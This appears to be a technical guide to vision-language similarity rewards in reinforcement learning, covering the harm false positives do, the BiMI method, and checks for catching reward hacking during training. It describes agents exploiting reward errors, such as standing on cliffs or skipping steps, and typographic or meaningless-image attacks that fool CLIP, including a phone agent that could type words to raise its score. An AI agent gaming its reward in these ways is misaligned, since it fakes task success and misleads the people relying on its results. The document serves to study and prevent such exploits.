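"A humanoid robot kneeling" passes every step when the likely mistake is standing still. "A red block on a blue block" fails step 2 if the likely mistake is stacking the blocks the other way round. "Three pegs in a box with no lid" fails step 3 if the likely mistake is leaving the lid on, and step 4 if it is putting in only two pegs. If the pegs are 7 pixels wide, a missing peg may also make the prompt fail steps 1 and 5. For that task, a program that counts the pegs in the box and checks for the lid would be a better reward than any prompt.

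## Testing the reward and catching false positives

A similarity reward can score a few hundred labelled frames correctly and still teach the wrong behaviour, because the agent searches for high scores and can find errors that the test frames don't include. Suppose the encoder wrongly gives a high score to one in every 1,000 frames the agent could reach. A random sample of 300 frames has a 74% chance of containing none of these errors. At the same rate, a humanoid trained for 10 million steps would encounter about 10,000 of them. It would then find many more, because each false reward makes the actions that led to it more likely.

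### A small false reward against a real goal

Suppose a robot has to put a cup in a sink, which takes 50 steps, earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. There is also a shelf five steps away, and a cup on the shelf wrongly earns 0.1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no time limit, leaving the cup on the shelf returns

$$0.99^5\times\frac{0.1}{1-0.99}\approx 9.5$$

Putting it in the sink returns only $0.99^{50}\approx 0.61$. A time limit helps only if it is very short, since eleven steps with a reward of 0.1 each return more than an immediate reward of 1.

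The table compares this error with three others.

| Error in the reward | Cup on the shelf | Cup in the sink |
|---|---|---|
| Shelf earns 0.1 at every step | 9.5 | 0.61 |
| Shelf earns 0.1 once | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| Shelf earns 1 once and ends the run | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Encoder misses half of all successes | 0 | 0.30 |

Missed successes, or false negatives, halve the return, but the sink is still the best choice. False positives can make the shelf better than the sink. If each reward is given only once, a small false positive is almost harmless, but a full-sized one near the start still makes the shelf the better choice.

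### Games in which the reward did worse than none

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested similarity rewards in three games where success is rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, the agent climbs ladders, avoids enemies and collects keys. In a Minigrid task it visits objects in a set order, and in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, it has to survive and mine a diamond. The agent received a list of written instructions for each game, and its reward was the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the current instruction and its recent behaviour. One version, Pixl2R, scored only the latest frame, and another, ELLM-, scored changes over several frames.

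The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on 80,000 labelled examples for Crafter and Minigrid, and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge. Agents trained with PPO still did no better with the resulting rewards than without them, and did much worse in two of the games. In Minigrid, plain PPO scored 24.9, while adding rewards from Pixl2R lowered the score to 12.4 and adding rewards from ELLM- lowered it to 19.4. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned reward across large areas of the map, even for falling off cliffs.

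Huang and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by replacing the encoder with rewards computed from the game's exact state. One version left out some of the correct rewards. Another kept them all and added one-off rewards of 0.1 in the wrong places. The false rewards did more damage at the same percentage, but that percentage was the share of correct rewards removed in the first version and the share of the map covered by false rewards in the second. This means 10% could be a few missing rewards or a great many false ones.

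A second experiment covered three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. Some agents also received a novelty bonus.

| Guidance added to PPO | Agents that reached the exit |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Correct instruction rewards | 100% |
| Novelty bonus | 100% |
| Novelty bonus and correct instruction rewards | 100% |
| Novelty bonus, with small false rewards near the targets | 73.3% |
| Novelty bonus, with instructions rewarded in any order | 16.7% |

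In the last case, the agent kept following the final instruction, to walk left to the door, without the key that opens it. It could have earned more reward by completing every step, but it never did.

An agent with only a novelty bonus always succeeded. Huang and colleagues treat it as an agent that missed every instruction reward, so they conclude that false positives are worse than misses. This conclusion holds for agents that have another way to explore. Without the novelty bonus, losing every instruction reward lowered success from 100% to 0%.

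They also give a theoretical argument that treats the reward as an estimate of how much the agent can still earn from a state. If the estimate is never too high in a certain technical sense, an existing theorem gives an upper limit on the harm. A single overestimate can break this condition, and the agent may then visit overestimated states more often. The argument compares upper limits on the harm, so it does not prove that every false positive does more harm than every miss.

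### BiMI: a reward that shrinks when it comes too often

To reduce false positives, Huang and colleagues propose BiMI, short for "binary mutual information":

$$r=\max\big(\mathbf{1}[p(l\mid\tau)\ge\hat q]-p(l),\ 0\big)$$

Here $p(l\mid\tau)$ is the similarity between instruction $l$ and the agent's recent behaviour $\tau$. The term in bold is 1 if this similarity reaches the threshold $\hat q$ and 0 otherwise. The program subtracts from this term $p(l)$, the share of steps in the agent's previous batch of runs that reached the threshold. If "climb the ladder" reached it in 2% of those steps, the reward for reaching it now is 0.98, and if it did so in 40%, the reward is 0.6.

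The subtraction is a simplified form of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A signal that appears whatever the agent does cannot show whether the agent climbed the ladder. The program gives each reward once and then moves to the next instruction, so the agent cannot collect a false reward repeatedly, although a false positive makes the program skip an instruction.

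The table gives scores that summarise success across each game's subtasks. DEIR is a novelty bonus.

| Guidance added to PPO | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R, binary reward only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
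| Pixl2R with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Huang and colleagues report average gains of 67% for Pixl2R and 22% for ELLM-, but over rewards that had mostly hurt performance. DEIR alone is a harder baseline. Adding BiMI to it clearly helped in Montezuma's Revenge, made little difference in Minigrid and lowered the score in Crafter. The researchers partly blame the drop on Crafter's fixed instructions, which did not cover emergencies such as a zombie attack. BiMI's subtraction also penalises actions that the agent has to repeat to survive, such as drinking water.

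The paper also describes the threshold inconsistently. Its pseudocode sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of correct examples' scores, which would reject about 90% of them. But the paper reports recall of about 95% or higher, which fits a threshold near the bottom of those scores. Either way, a threshold based only on correct examples cannot control how many failures pass.

More recent work also supports missing some successes to avoid false positives. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL, a generative model, whether recordings of a robot showed success. When the robot had to fit a nut onto a peg, the reward rose with the ordinary instruction, but the robot never succeeded.

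The researchers then had a model rewrite the instruction and tested each version on three demonstrations. They cut each demonstration off at every step and used the unfinished recordings as failures. For moving a can, the new wording lowered the false positive rate from 26.1% to 0%, but it also lowered the share of successes recognised from 100% to 68.8%. Policies trained with the stricter wording did better. They measured the 0% on the same demonstrations they used to choose the wording, so the rate on new behaviour is probably higher.

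### Written words and meaningless images

People can also produce false positives on purpose. Goh (2021) described typographic attacks, in which written words change what CLIP recognises, in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. In an example shown in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note on it as an iPod. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) found that adding text to images lowered CLIP's average accuracy across ten image collections from 61.55% to 34.59%.

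The effect depends heavily on the encoder. *SCAM* (2025) tested encoders on photographs with and without misleading handwritten words. The words lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 from 99.1% to 40.1%. Accuracy fell further, to 33.9%, for the version that takes larger input images, perhaps because the words are clearer in them. A SigLIP model of similar size still scored 86.5% with the words present.

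A wrong label can also lead a robot to pick up the wrong object. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) placed stickers with the name of the target object in simulated homes. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 test runs, and in some runs the robot grasped and delivered the wrong object. The original robot used a detector that such stickers do not affect, so the researchers added CLIP to the system. They also tested only runs in which they could clearly attribute a failure to the sticker.

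An image without words can fool CLIP too. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023), Freiberger, Kun and colleagues searched for a single image that would match the titles of ten famous artworks. With access to CLIP's weights, they made a meaningless image that scored about 0.54 with each of the ten titles, while the real artworks scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles.

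Another of their searches used only the scores, as a reinforcement learning agent does. The image it found scored between 0.32 and 0.38, matching or beating each artwork's score on that artwork's own title. The search tried about 560,000 images, far fewer than the frames in one humanoid run. But the search could produce almost any image, while a humanoid can only change its pose in front of a camera.

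No published case seems to show a robot or game agent discovering by itself that written words fool CLIP. In these attacks, people added the text. The closest example from reinforcement learning is the image generator that wrote numbers into its pictures, though the judge was LLaVA rather than CLIP. Agents have found accidental false positives, such as the cliffs in Montezuma's Revenge and the sky in Minecraft.

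A phone agent has the best opportunity to discover the trick because it can type. If the goal is to open Gmail, typing "Gmail" into a search box might raise the score. In a simulator, the programmer can remove written labels from the scene. Where that is impossible, *Dyslexify* (2025) suppresses the parts of CLIP that respond to written words, without any fine-tuning. Iranmanesh and Liu note that such defences reduce but do not eliminate the errors.

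### Why the household and phone agents did not show reward hacking

Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking in Playhouse or on the Android phone, although the similarity reward stayed above the true reward. Their finding is consistent with the definition in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which requires performance on the true goal to get worse.

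Baumli and colleagues' setup differed from the games in several ways that probably helped. They compared each goal with a fixed list of other goals, gave a binary reward and ended each run at the first reward of 1. Many of their goals were also visible in a single frame, while the game agents had to follow long lists of instructions.

A binary reward also needs its errors to be rare or hard to reach. Gumbsch and colleagues also used a binary reward, and it still rose without any success. Baumli and colleagues' curves compare the similarity reward during training with true success on separate test goals, so some of the gap may come from harder goals instead of false positives.

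### Before training: labels, a plot and a threshold

A programmer can start with about 400 labelled frames, for example 150 successes, 150 near misses and 100 ordinary states. The frames should come from many runs, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Frames from just before a success make useful near misses.

The next step is to plot the scores of the three groups separately. If near misses score as high as successes, no threshold will separate them, and the prompt, camera or encoder has to change. If scores vary more with the room or lighting than with success, the encoder is responding mainly to the background.

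The programmer can then use the precision-recall curve to choose a threshold, but precision depends on how often success occurs:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{Rp}{Rp+F(1-p)}$$

Here $R$ is the recall, $F$ is the share of failures that pass the threshold, and $p$ is the share of frames that show success. Suppose $R$ is 0.9 and $F$ is 0.02. If half the test frames show success, precision is 98%. Early in training, when perhaps one frame in 1,000 shows success, precision is 4%, so about 96% of the rewards are false.

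This may partly explain why Huang and colleagues' agents did badly in Crafter even though the reward model had a reported precision of 0.98. The researchers attribute the problem to behaviour that was missing from the test data. The published figures are also inconsistent. A precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.97 should give an F1 score of about 0.98, but the paper reports 0.85, which would imply a precision of about 0.76 if the recall is correct.

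The programmer should therefore calculate precision for the success rate expected early in training. This requires a good estimate of $F$, and 250 labelled failures are too few, because even if none passes, the true rate could be about 1%. An untrained agent can supply thousands more, since nearly all its frames show failure and a person only has to check those that pass. If 20 of 10,000 pass wrongly, $F$ is 0.2% and precision rises to 31%. A higher threshold may increase precision further, as long as the agent still earns some correct rewards.

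### During training: compare, watch and stop

The next step is a short training run, perhaps 5% of the planned steps. Its episodes should have a fixed length, as in the CartPole experiment, unless the reward itself ends them. A second agent should train without the similarity reward, which adds nothing if that agent does just as well.

For each saved copy of the policy, the programmer can sample 50 episodes, have a person or the simulator judge them, and count the false successes, which are episodes that are successes according to the reward but not the judge. If this count goes from 4 to 5 to 15 over three successive copies while true successes go from 8 to 16 to 14, the agent has probably found a false positive. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses similar measures for multimodal language models, including a "reward-oracle gap". EPIC distance is less suitable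 for this check because it can hide a rare exploit.

Random samples can also miss a trick that the agent has just discovered. If the trick appears in 2% of episodes, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of missing it. The programmer should also watch the 20 highest-scoring episodes, where the trick is most likely to appear. A raw score well above that of any labelled success is another warning sign, as with the meaningless image.

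Training should stop when the similarity reward keeps rising but true success stalls or falls. The checkpoint to keep is the last one before the two diverged, because the one with the highest similarity reward could be the one that exploits the encoder best. After correcting the reward, the programmer has to recompute any stored rewards.

| What the programmer sees | Likely problem | First change to try |
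|---|---|---|
| Near misses score like successes | The score misses the deciding detail | Closer camera, new prompt or fine-tuning |
| An untrained agent often passes the threshold | The test set lacks common failures | Add those frames and raise the threshold |
| Reward and true success both stay near zero | The threshold is too strict, or exploration is too weak | Lower the threshold slightly or add a novelty bonus |
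| Reward rises while true success stays at zero | The agent found a false positive before the goal | Watch the highest-scoring episodes and add their frames as negatives |
| Both rise, then true success falls | Reward hacking | Return to the last good copy and correct the reward |
| The agent waits beside the goal and keeps earning | The reward pays repeatedly for the same state | Pay once or reward only new progress |
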